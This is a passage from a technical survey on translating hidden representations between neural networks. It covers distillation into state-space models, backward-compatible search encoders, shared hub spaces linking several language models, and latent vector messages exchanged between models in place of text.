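Gorbett and Jana also passed one model's translated states through another's head, but they kept both models frozen, whereas here the student can change to suit the head. The reported scores measure how well the student answers on its own, not whether the teacher could use its vectors. *CoT2Align* (2025), for example, raised dual-space distillation's score on Dolly, a set of instructions, from 26.3 to 27.4.

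### Turning a transformer into a state-space model

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which is cheaper for long texts. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, into a state-space model called Phi-Mamba. The two operations have a common form: in each layer, a matrix M specifies how much every token contributes to every other. Their method, MOHAWK, matches each layer of the student with the same layer of the teacher in three stages:

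1. Give both layers the output of the teacher's previous layer, and train the student's mixing matrix to be close to the teacher's attention matrix.
2. With the same inputs, train the student's whole mixing block to produce the same output vectors as the teacher's attention block.
3. Copy all the teacher's other weights, including the token table and the prediction head, and train the complete student on the teacher's output probabilities.

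Trained on 3 billion tokens of text, Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks. Phi-1.5 averaged 64.9%, and a similar state-space model trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens averaged 59.6%. In a comparison using 5 billion tokens, training on outputs alone gave 54.5%. Adding the second stage, which matches the vectors, raised this to 62.3%, and adding the first as well raised it to 62.7%, so matching the vectors accounts for nearly all of the benefit. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes the same stages in work on models that keep some attention.

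Feature copying works here without a projector, even though the architectures differ. This is probably because the student keeps the teacher's width, depth and most of its weights, so only the mixing blocks have to learn, and the surrounding layers fix the coordinates their outputs must use. The second stage alone is a form of stitching, because the new blocks had not been trained together and relied on the teacher's other layers. The resulting model averaged 53.3%, but on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored only 18.9%, compared with the teacher's 53.4%.

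### Training a new encoder to fit an old database

In distillation, the teacher is usually the stronger model. But when a company replaces its search encoder, the new encoder should be better than the old one, and its query vectors should still work with the old encoder's stored vectors. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to train such an encoder in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, using face recognition as the example.

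The old encoder was trained together with a classifier that stores one weight vector per person, and the encoder's vectors for a person cluster around that weight vector. Backward-compatible training freezes this classifier and adds a second term to the new encoder's loss:

L = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder)

The new encoder must produce vectors that both classifiers assign to the right person. A new vector therefore has to fall in that person's old cluster, but it doesn't have to match the old vector for the same photograph.

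The experiment trained the old encoder on half of the people in the training set and the new one on all of them. Verification is the share of matching pairs accepted when one in 10,000 non-matching pairs is also accepted. Search is the share of queries identified correctly at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Encoder for queries | Encoder for stored vectors | Verification (%) | Search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
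| Old | Old | 77.9 | 59.3 |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New, with a penalty on distance from the old vectors | Old | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 80.3 | 67.2 |
| New, backward-compatible | Same | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| New, trained independently | Same | 87.0 | 76.9 |

The backward-compatible encoder improves search immediately, without re-encoding any photographs. Once the company re-encodes everything, however, this encoder performs 1.6 points worse at verification and 3.0 points worse at search than one trained without the compatibility constraint. An improved version, which builds classifier weights for the new people from the old encoder's average vectors, reached 70.7% in search on the old database and narrowed the search gap after re-encoding to 2.5 points.

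The method failed when the new encoder could produce only non-negative coordinates, and when the old and new encoders used very different classification losses. Compatibility also weakened over successive upgrades. With a first-generation database, the third-generation encoder scored 54.0% in verification, below the second-generation encoder's 56.3%, although the third was the better encoder. Both scored well above the first-generation encoder's 41.5%.

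Shen and colleagues suspect that the distance penalty failed because it is too local and restrictive. *MixBCT* (2023) also argues that copying old vectors limits the new model, and that methods based on class centres do badly when a weak old encoder spreads out the vectors within each class. Its method trains the new model on a mixture of old and new vectors, so that the constraint adapts to that spread.

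Newer work tries to separate the temporary need for compatibility from the final encoder. *RELAY* (2026) trains the query encoder first and keeps using it while re-encoding the database once. After a final refinement of the query encoder, the share of queries with a correct first result was within 0.97 percentage points of joint training's.

### Fitting a map or constraining the training

Constrained training is possible only for someone who controls the model's training. *When the Bill Falls* leaves such methods out because most companies choose between encoders that others have released. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) adds that training from scratch under a constraint can compromise the new model's own objective, and that fine-tuning can disturb what the model has already learned. It trains only an adapter on stored vectors, so its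 method is a fitted map rather than constrained training.

A fitted map doesn't change the new encoder, so nothing is lost once the old database is gone. It can also be enough when the two encoders are successive versions of one system. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a deployed service that uses a linear transformation to map each new version's embeddings to the previous version's, so that the models that use them don't always need retraining. Live tests of the service showed no loss.

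Whether the constraint hurts depends mostly on which model is better. Matching a weaker predecessor holds a new encoder back, but matching a stronger teacher can improve a small one. *LEAF* (Vujanic and Rückstiess, 2025) trained an encoder with 23 million parameters to reproduce the vectors of one with 109 million. The smaller encoder scored 53.9 on BEIR, a collection of search tests, compared with 50.9 for an encoder of the same size trained with the teacher's own procedure and data.

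Vujanic and Rückstiess train the student only to minimize the distance between its vector and the teacher's. This loss is much like the penalty that failed for Shen and colleagues, but here it doesn't compete with another objective. Vujanic and Rückstiess mention that Yoon and Arik found such regression insufficient for a small converter between two frozen encoders, and they attribute the difference to training the whole student.

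### Whether student and teacher can exchange vectors

*LEAF* directly tests whether a search can compare a student's vectors with its teacher's without a translator. The teacher encodes the documents and the student encodes the queries. This setup scored 54.8 on BEIR, compared with 53.9 for the student alone and 56.1 for the teacher alone. On another set of search tests, a second student, with a teacher 15 times its size, scored 47.3 alone and 51.8 with the teacher's document vectors, while the teacher alone scored 55.4.

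The exchange works even though the student's vectors don't exactly match the teacher's. The average distance between the first student's vector and its teacher's was about 0.3, on a scale where identical vectors have distance 0 and opposite ones 2, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.95. Unlike a FitNets student, this one keeps its final projection layer, so its output is in the teacher's space. The student could have used a different tokenizer, and training it required no access to the teacher's internals. Training did require more than six million texts with the teacher's vectors for them, and up to 100 hours on one graphics card. The test covers only English sentence encoders.

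Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, tested whether layers of a student language model could be swapped for its teacher's. They made the student by removing about half the layers of the teacher, Qwen3-4B, and training the rest on 2.1 billion tokens to predict text, match the teacher's outputs and keep each layer's hidden states close in direction to the teacher's. Then they replaced single student layers with blocks of the teacher's layers, without further training. Accuracy rose smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's as they replaced more layers. The hybrids did about as well as models of the same size distilled separately, so the student's and the teacher's layers could use each other's hidden states.

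Starting the student from the teacher's layers seems to matter more than the feature loss. When the student had learned only to predict text, the exchange still worked, though less stably at the first and last layers. When the student started from random weights and trained with all three losses, putting teacher layers back brought almost no gain. This second result is less conclusive than it looks, because 2.1 billion tokens is very little for training a language model from scratch, and the method requires a reasonably capable student. The exchange also worked between separately released models, with layers from BERT working inside DistilBERT, a smaller version that had started with half of BERT's layers.

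The method also requires both networks to have the same width, which rules out the many distilled language models that are narrower than their teachers as well as shallower. Neither study tests a capable student that has its own pretrained weights and has learned to match another model's intermediate hidden states, which is the case that matters most for models from different developers.

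## Connecting many models through one common space

Translating in both directions between every pair of ten models takes 90 maps, nine from each model. If the models instead share a common space, called a hub, each needs only one adapter into it and one out of it, for a total of 20. An eleventh model would add 20 pairwise maps, or two adapters. Three models need six pairwise maps or six adapters, so a hub reduces the number only when there are four or more models.

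Translating through a hub can add error because each vector passes through two approximations instead of one. If each adapter preserved 90% of the variance and the losses were independent, the translated vector would preserve about 81%. Information is also lost if the hub has too few dimensions to represent it or if the examples used to fit the hub contained none of it, even when a direct translation between the two models would have preserved it.

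Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* that separately fitted pairwise maps need not agree, so translating a vector from model A to model C through model B can give a different result from translating it directly. A hub avoids this problem because it offers only one route between any two models.

### Hubs for human languages

The first large common spaces connected human languages instead of networks. LASER, which Artetxe and Schwenk introduced in 2018, has one encoder for 93 languages. In training, a decoder had to produce a translation from the encoder's vector alone. The encoder received no label for the input language, and translations of the same sentence ended up close together. A classifier trained on English vectors could then classify text in the other languages without retraining.

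SONAR, by Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), extended this to 200 languages and kept the decoder, so its vectors can be turned back into text. Its training combined translation, rebuilding corrupted sentences, and a penalty on the distance between the vectors of translations. The text space was then frozen, and a speech encoder for each of 37 languages learned to reproduce the vector of the transcript. This let the decoder turn spoken sentences into text in any of the 200 languages. SONAR found matching translations more reliably than LASER's third version, and its translations were competitive with those of a standard translation model, although each sentence had to pass through a single vector of 1,024 numbers.

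Meta's Large Concept Model (2024) generates text inside this space. It predicts the SONAR vector of the next sentence from those of the sentences so far, and the frozen decoder turns the prediction into words. Training it only to minimise the distance to the correct vector works badly, because several continuations are plausible and their average may not decode to any of them. The team therefore also trained versions that sample a vector by diffusion, the technique behind image generators. They scaled one design to seven billion parameters and reported that it generalised better than language models of its size to languages it was not trained on. SONAR-LLM (2025) also predicts sentence vectors but trains through the frozen decoder, so that the loss depends on the words a predicted vector produces. Stitching involves the same choice between matching vectors directly and training on the task.

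A language-neutral vector keeps what translations have in common and may lose the rest. For example, French and German distinguish an informal from a formal "you", but English doesn't. An encoder trained only to translate into English could drop the distinction, and no decoder could then restore it in German. Training a model to rebuild the original sentence, as SONAR does, helps preserve such details. But SONAR's vector has 1,024 numbers regardless of sentence length, so long sentences and exact strings such as links and reference numbers are harder to recover.

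Language models are not language-neutral by default. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models from different developers and found that all of them placed code and non-English text far from everything else.

### A hub made of rotations

Generalized Procrustes analysis, which Gower published in 1975, extends the best-rotation fit to any number of spaces:

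1. Take one model's centred vectors as a provisional consensus.
2. Rotate every model's vectors to fit the consensus as closely as possible, using the Procrustes formula.
3. Replace the consensus with the average of the rotated vectors, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

If Q_A and Q_B are the resulting rotations, a vector x from model A translates to Q_BᵀQ_A x in model B. Each model's adapter out of the hub is the transpose of its adapter into the hub, so ten models need only ten matrices.

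Achara and colleagues tested this on TED talk transcripts in ten languages, using a separate pretrained encoder for each. The table shows how often the top-ranked result was the matching translation.

| Method | Three languages, average | Ten languages, average | Ten languages, worst pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate rotation for each pair | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.230 |
| Hub of rotations | 0.572 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
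| Hub of linear maps that may stretch | 0.628 | 0.487 | 0.288 |
| Hub of rotations with a correction | 0.637 | 0.503 | 0.314 |

Going through the hub did not reduce accuracy here. Accuracy falls as languages are added, but it falls just as much with separate rotations, which don't depend on the number of languages. The drop is probably due to harder pairs in the larger set.

The correction in the last row starts from the finished hub. For each input, Achara and colleagues average the directions of all the models' vectors, then train one small network, shared by all models, to move each vector towards that average while keeping it close to its original direction. On photographs with spoken captions, this raised audio-to-vision retrieval from about 15% to 29%. Moving vectors towards the average also removes some of the information that only one model represents. This helps search, but a network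 receiving the vectors may need that information. Achara and colleagues recommend uncorrected rotations when a task depends on each model's own geometry, or when the models are so weakly related that their average is unreliable.

A hub can also help translate between two models that match poorly. In one test, the direct map between two image networks was weak because they had learned from different views of the data. Translation accuracy between the two rose steadily as Achara and colleagues added ordinary models to the hub.

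Gabriel and colleagues reported a bigger advantage for the hub across five models, including Mamba, a state-space model. At the final layer, a hub of rotations averaged 0.91 and 0.93 on two sets of texts when retrieving among 32 candidates, while separate linear maps averaged 0.82 and 0.85. But they fitted each linear map, which had up to four million parameters, on only 128 texts, while the rotations had just 100 dimensions. The gain therefore probably comes from using rotations and fewer dimensions, not from the hub, since Achara and colleagues found almost no difference when both designs used rotations.

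### The Universal Activation Bus

In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim, Mun and Han presented the Universal Activation Bus, a hub for hidden states from the middle of language models. They built it from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They trained it on 1.4 million positions in web text, instructions, code and mathematics where all four tokenizers have a token boundary.

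A hidden state h from model m enters the hub in three steps:

1. The normalisation N_m standardises each coordinate and then whitens the result. The small constant added for whitening is 1% of the average variance.
2. The linear adapter A_m maps the result to 3,072 dimensions.
3. A small network Φ_in, the same for every model, produces the hub vector.

The way out reverses this with a second shared network Φ_out and a second linear adapter B_m:

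E_m(h) = Φ_in(A_m N_m(h))

D_m(z) = N_m⁻¹(B_m Φ_out(z))

Translating from m to n means computing D_n(E_m(h)). Training minimizes the sum of three losses. The first is the error after encoding a state into the hub and decoding it back to its own model. The second is the error after decoding it to a different model, compared with that model's own state for the same text. The third, with a weight of 0.1, is a contrastive loss that trains two models' hub vectors for the same text to be closer than their vectors for different texts in the batch. The first two losses use whitened states, so massive activations can't dominate them.

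To add a model, Kim and colleagues freeze all existing components, so translations between the existing models can't change. They compute the new model's normalisation, then train only its two adapters to reduce its reconstruction error and the distance between its hub vector and the average of the four original models' hub vectors.

OLMo-2-7B was added in this way. With 10,000 matched positions, the hub matched its states to the other models' 99.6% of the time among 3,600 candidates. Using 100,000 positions hardly improved this. On texts from other datasets, many of them close in meaning, retrieval accuracy with the larger sample was 61–69%. With only 3,000 positions, retrieval accuracy on familiar text was still about 89%, but rebuilding OLMo's own states was less accurate than always predicting their average, so retrieval was again the easier test.

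The hub's width limits reconstruction. Whitening makes all directions vary about equally, so reducing OLMo's 4,096 coordinates to 3,072 dimensions should preserve about 75% of the variance. The measured figure is 73%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, the expected figure is 86% and the measured figure is 83%. Kim and colleagues are cautious about attributing the loss to width because the models also differ in other ways, but width seems to account for nearly all of it.

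### What the connected models could use

Kim and colleagues trained one probe on the four original models' hub vectors for each of nine properties, such as refusal and sentiment. The probes transferred well to OLMo, with an average AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. Probes trained separately on each original model's own hidden states averaged 0.963.

As in Kim and Han's anchor study, some probes may be detecting the dataset instead of the property. For example, the toxic examples are online comments, while the non-toxic ones are news articles. Sentiment and emotion are better tests because each draws both classes from a single dataset. On OLMo, the shared probes scored 0.97 for sentiment and 0.86 for emotion, about as well as the original models or better. Gabriel and colleagues found a similar confound in their own hub. A question's position there seemed to predict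 whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but it indicated only the type of question, since Pythia had answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly and none of 24 arithmetic questions.

Information can reach the hub and still be lost before it reaches the receiver. Kim and colleagues translated states into Qwen2.5-7B's space and gave them to an existing tool that describes that model's states in words. A classifier given the descriptions of OLMo's states recognised at least 86% of the examples for eight of the properties, but only 6% for sentiment. The probe had easily detected sentiment in OLMo's hub vectors, so the loss occurred later, either in the translation out of the hub or in the description.

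In the most demanding test, model A processed a text up to its middle layer, and its translated state replaced model B's own state at the last position. B's remaining layers then predicted the next token. Across all pairs of different models, this prediction matched B's normal one in 72–88% of cases. The models' normal predictions match each other in only 59–67% of cases, so the hybrid behaves mostly like B. Sending B's own state into the hub and back gave 92–98% agreement with B's normal predictions.

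This is only a partial stitch, because B had processed the whole text itself and kept its own states at every earlier position. The state at the last position does matter, since replacing it with zeros in a related test raised the loss on the next token by 4.5 to 8.7 nats, while translated states raised it by at most 0.4. But a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally processes, so a better control would be a translated state from a different text that ends in the same word. That would show how much B uses A's information about the text.

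### The models that failed the screening

Kim and colleagues screened candidate models before building the hub. They fitted a ridge map between each candidate's standardised states and those of Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 matched positions, and kept candidates that reached at least 50% top-1 retrieval among 4,096. Their appendix lists nine candidates.

| Candidate | Top-1 retrieval (%) | Decision |
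| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6 | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3 | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9 | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6 | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7 | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7 | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1 | Rejected |

More than half of the candidates failed, and none of those came near the threshold. The same models passed and failed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. Ten more models joined later with at least 99.9% retrieval, but all belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM or Falcon families that the hub was built from. OLMo is the only model from another family, and it had passed the screening. So the results show what is possible among compatible models but don't measure how common compatibility is.

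Such a sharp division is strange, because if models differed gradually in what they represent, some should have scored 30% or 60%. A technical cause, such as mismatched positions, could explain it better. Four of the rejected models (all except Apertus) have SentencePiece-type tokenizers, which the accepted models don't use. According to the appendix, the chosen positions fall on token boundaries at least 99.8% of the time in the models that passed, but it gives no figure for the others. If the positions were slightly off in the rejected models, the map would have been fitted to states for different texts. A few extreme activations could also have spoiled the fit by inflating the standard deviations and leaving the ordinary differences between inputs very small. Neither explanation has been tested, and the first doesn't cover Apertus.

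### One dictionary of features for several models

*SharedSAE* gives a reason to doubt that Gemma is incompatible. It connects a smaller model of the same generation, Gemma-3-1B, with Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. Its hub is a sparse autoencoder. The four models share its 32,768 features, only 128 of which are active for each token, but each model has its own encoder and decoder.

During training, the method selects these features jointly for all the models. It divides each model's vector of feature strengths by its length, adds the vectors and keeps the 128 largest entries. Without the division, Gemma would supply 93% of the total, because the typical sizes of the four models' states differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Half of the time, the method instead uses one randomly chosen model to select the features for all of them, so that each model can later be used without the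 others. Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's states, both from that model's feature strengths and from those of the other models.

Used alone, each model's part of the dictionary explained an average of 80% of the variance in that model's states, compared with 83% for autoencoders trained separately. For a given token, about 59 of the 128 features were the same in all four models. Feature labels written for one model usually fitted the others, but only about a tenth of the labels tested were clear enough to count. Features with the same label had only moderately similar effects on the output, correlating at about 0.5 between models.

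New models can be added while the dictionary stays frozen. When *SharedSAE* left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, the added model reached 97–98% of the variance explained by its own separate autoencoder. Qwen3.5-2B also reached 97%, although most of its layers use a different kind of attention from the original four. It had to learn to select features by itself during the fit, and reached only 43% without that step.

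### Why the middle layers worked here

Gorbett and Jana got no correct answers when they mapped middle-layer states between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, whereas the Universal Activation Bus works at half depth. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to the Llama model Gorbett and Jana used, both connected to the bus with near-perfect retrieval.

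Whitening alone doesn't explain it either. In the bus's own screening, a ridge map between Llama and Qwen at half depth reached 98.6% retrieval on standardised states, without whitening. Whitening is an invertible linear map, so it changes how much different errors count but doesn't let a linear translator represent anything new. The change matters most for rotations, which can't rescale a direction. In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions accounted for 98–99.8% of the variance. Their hub of rotations, fitted without whitening, fell to between 0.26 and 0.40 there, while separate linear maps reached 0.56 to 0.67.

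The measure is the most likely explanation. On the bus, the receiver's remaining layers predict one token from one translated state and the receiver's own states for the rest of the text. Gorbett and Jana's test apparently skipped those layers, and the bus's translations would probably fail that test too. Zhang and Xin's transfer between Pythia models failed even with the remaining layers, but they used a plain linear map, so normalisation may have mattered. Running the next-token test on the bus without whitening would show how much whitening contributes.

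*SharedSAE* offers stronger evidence that a receiver can compute with another model's states. It encoded one model's states at matched positions throughout a text, decoded them into another model and ran that model's remaining layers. On a scale where 0 is the loss with an average state and 1 is the normal loss, the receivers scored 0.92 to 0.96, versus 0.95 to 0.97 with their own feature strengths. This test was at about 85% depth, where few layers remain. At half depth, *SharedSAE* reports only reconstruction between models, which was slightly better than at 85%.

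Similarity scores don't establish which depth is best. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that how similarity changed with depth depended on the measure and the kind of input. When measured with rotations and linear maps, for example, agreement on syntax rose through the middle layers while agreement on meaning declined.

### Choosing, versioning and extending a hub

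For two or three models, or when every model sends to the same receiver, pairwise maps are simpler and at least as accurate. For a larger group, the best type of hub depends on its purpose. Rotations are the safest start when several unknown tools will use the vectors. A corrected hub suits search. Adapters trained to rebuild each model's own states are better when the receiver has to continue computing, and a shared dictionary is worth training if people will label the features.

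The hub should be at least as wide as its widest member, since the bus lost a quarter of OLMo's variance by being narrower. It should also be fitted on every kind of content it will carry. When Gabriel and colleagues added code and non-English text to the fit, retrieval on new examples of these rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while retrieval on ordinary English fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. A hub fitted without mathematical notation retrieved the right expression from ten candidates only 30% of the time, although it reached 90% on lists and commands, which it hadn't seen either.

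A more capable model isn't necessarily a better member. Achara and colleagues found that candidates that agreed with the existing consensus were usually more useful, and that networks trained on corrupted data could slightly harm the original members. A screening like the bus's is a quick first test, but it should use more than one reference model, and any rejection should prompt a check of token positions and extreme coordinates. Models that fail against Llama might also fit each other well enough to form a second hub, though nobody seems to have tried this with the five rejected models.

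Once tools depend on a hub, its coordinates should stay fixed. In Achara and colleagues' tests, refitting all the rotations after adding a model gave the best accuracy, but fitting only the new model's rotation came close and still slightly beat pairwise maps. It is therefore reasonable to add models to a frozen hub and refit all the rotations only for a new numbered version, with a map between each version and the next. Each version has to include the normalisation statistics, the layer used from each model, the shared modules and the adapters, because changing any of them changes the coordinates. If a developer fine-tunes a model in the hub, its adapters need to be retested and possibly refitted.

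Adding a model to a hub also requires the original texts. *SharedSAE* stores the character position of every matched token, so a new model can be run on the same texts to produce states at the same positions, without changing the stored data. The new model should then be tested in both directions with every existing member, and should pass separately for each kind of content. OLMo's average scores looked good, but it was the hardest of the connected models to translate into, and nearly all of its sentiment examples were misread after translation into Qwen.

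## Latent messages between language models from different developers

A latent message consists of vectors that one language model sends to another in place of text. The hub experiments showed that a model can predict a single token from the translated state of another developer's model, but a useful message must also let the receiver answer at least as well as it would with text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on latent communication up to mid-July 2026. Twelve assume that the sender and receiver are the same model, and only two address the harder case of models with different architectures.

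The usual argument for latent messages is that text discards information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state has thousands of coordinates and can reflect the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives it considered. But this compares one vector with one token, and a 500-token message can carry more than 8,000 bits. Liu also points out that a richer message can harm the receiver if the two models' representations don't match.

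### Identical weights

Even a copy of the same model can't read the sender's final hidden states directly, because its first layer expects input embeddings. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, convert one into the other without any training:

1. The sender writes its message as usual. StateBridge keeps the final hidden states at the last 64 tokens and ignores any reasoning that came before the message.
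2. It looks up the input embeddings of the same 64 tokens, which gives 64 pairs of vectors.
3. It centres and whitens both sets, finds the best rotation from the hidden states to the embeddings, and restores the embeddings' average and spread.
4. It rescales each vector to the average length of a token embedding. In Qwen3-4B, final hidden states are about 140 times as long as input embeddings, and vectors that are too long would attract too much of the receiver's attention.
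5. It moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest token embedding and places all 64 before the receiver's prompt.

The tests used a planner, a critic, a refiner and a final answerer. All four agents in a run shared the same weights. The table gives average scores in percent, over five tests for the first two models and eight for the others.

| Model | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, StateBridge |
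| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| OLMo3-7B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

StateBridge beat text by 2.8 to 4.1 points on average, and text was better in only three of the 26 combinations of model and test. Part of the advantage may come from sending less, since the text agents exchange whole messages while StateBridge sends only the last 64 positions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, text messages lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 86.0% alone to 77.0%, while StateBridge raised it to 87.3%. Sending only the last 64 tokens of each message as ordinary text would be a fairer comparison, but the ablations don't include it.

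It is also unclear how much the vectors contain beyond those tokens. Qwen3-4B's hidden states have 2,560 coordinates, and in a space that large, centring and whitening make almost any 64 distinct vectors equally far from one another. A rotation can then place one set exactly on the other, and undoing the whitening returns the input embeddings of the 64 tokens. So if the code follows the published equations for one message at a time, the latent message is nearly the same as the end of the text. The ridge map's score doesn't fit this account. A ridge map can also fit 64 pairs almost exactly, but it averaged only 74.9% on Qwen3-4B, so the two maps must have produced different vectors. The code may instead fit one rotation to a batch of many messages.

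Replacing the message with random noise lowered the average to 48.8%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come just from adding vectors. But noise did much worse than a single agent with no message, so this control mainly shows that noise is harmful. Using a message from a different question would test whether the content matters.

Latent messages can fail even between models with identical weights. LatentMAS, a method that passes on the sender's stored attention states, averaged 55.1% on OLMo3-7B, far below the score with text messages. Marincat found that agents built on the same frozen model can't read each other's packets if they learned separately to write them. StateBridge avoids that problem because it has no trained parts, but it doesn't translate between different models, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work.

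### Different sizes in one family

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, studied six sender–receiver pairs of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The sender passes its attention cache to the receiver as the message. As a transformer processes a text, every layer stores several pairs of short vectors for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. A receiver with a suitable cache can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

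Each direction between two models needs its own adapter. The adapter removes the position information from the sender's keys, translates each group of keys and values with a separate small network, and adds positions in the receiver's format. When Qwen3-4B is the receiver, the networks total about 300 million parameters.

The adapter first trains for 30,000 steps to reproduce the cache that the receiver would compute from the same text. It then trains for another 2,000 steps to make the receiver write correct solutions to problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), the algebra part of MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The receiver gets the question in about half of these examples and only the cache in the rest.

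The next table shows accuracy, averaged over the six pairs, when the receiver also gets the question. Training did not use the last three tests.

| Test | In training | Receiver alone | Text | Cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Yes | 82.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| MATH-500 | Similar problems | 46.6 | 70.9 | 83.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Yes | 90.9 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | No | 69.6 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
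| MedQA | No | 55.1 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| OpenBookQA | No | 90.3 | 89.6 | 91.5 |

The cache outperformed text for every pair on the first three tests, but in only seven of 18 comparisons on the others. Chen and colleagues estimate that text used 2.6 to 4.3 times as much computation as the cache, because the sender had to write a message of about 1,000 tokens. Their estimate leaves out the adapter, its training and the time to send the cache.

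The gain over the receiver alone may have little to do with the sender. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B received the question together with its own cache, without an adapter, which amounts to reading the question twice. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, about the same as with a translated cache from the 8B model (91.8%) or the 14B model (91.1%). The 82.4% for Qwen3-4B alone came from a different evaluation run, so it may be too low.

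In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues set most of the cache to zero. When the receiver was given the question, it still scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the 288 groups kept, and ten randomly chosen groups worked equally well. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when most of the cache was kept. A receiver that has the question barely needs the message, so its accuracy is weak evidence that communication took place.

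The results are more informative when the receiver was not given the question. It solved 82–91% of the GSM8K problems from the cache alone, so the cache almost certainly carried their content. The cache's advantage over text is less impressive. The cache scored higher in 33 of 36 comparisons, but text scored only 19–28% on the four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%. These senders can answer such questions, so their text messages probably left out the answer options or the chosen letter. A better instruction to the sender might have removed much of this advantage.

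Zhang and Xin's transfer between two Pythia models, described earlier, failed even within one family. The inserted vectors had an average length of 0.85 instead of about 69, but correcting the length barely helped. Translated states from the wrong questions did about as badly as those from the right ones, so their content made almost no difference. Adding a small amount of the translated vector to the receiver's own state gave 9.3%, compared with 8.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

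This experiment had little chance of showing a benefit. With a text message from the sender, the receiver answered only 8.3% of the 396 questions correctly, so the smaller model's messages probably contained nothing useful. The informative result is the damage from replacing the states.

### From Mistral to Qwen

Chen and colleagues also trained an adapter from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, which come from different developers and use different tokenizers. They matched the caches at positions where both tokenizers had reached the same character, then used the same two phases of training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

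| Test | Qwen alone | Text, question visible | Cache, question visible | Text, question hidden | Cache, question hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 79.6 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 78.3 | 91.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 54.2 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
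| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |

With the question visible, the cache beats text on all six tests. But text from Mistral lowers Qwen's accuracy on three of them, so beating text means little there. Which model sends the cache also seems to matter little. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 79.6% with Mistral's cache, 83.4% with Qwen3-8B's and 82.6% with Qwen3-14B's. If the caches supplied mathematical reasoning, Mistral's should have been much less useful, because Mistral is much worse at mathematics, as the effect of its text messages suggests.

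The last two columns are the best evidence that a latent message can pass between models from different developers. Qwen solved 65% of the GSM8K problems from Mistral's translated cache without seeing the problems themselves. The answers are numbers and hard to guess, so the cache must have carried the problems' content. However, the cache scored higher than text only on the three tests related to its training, and up to 11 points lower on the other three. Accuracy was also far below the 91% that Qwen3-4B reached with a hidden question and a cache from Qwen3-8B, so passing messages between different developers' models seems to lose a lot of information.

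### Sending vectors through the image input

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, use models that accept both text and images. Such a model converts an image into a series of vectors and places them among the input embeddings of the text. Its language layers have therefore already learned to read vectors that correspond to no words, and the Vision Wormhole puts the latent message there:

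1. The sender continues from its prompt without choosing words. At each step, it feeds its last hidden state, rescaled to the length of a token embedding, back in as the next input.
2. An encoder turns this sequence into a fixed number of message vectors.
3. One affine map takes these vectors into a common space, and another takes them from there into the receiver's message space.
4. The receiver's decoder turns them into changes to the vectors of a dummy image.

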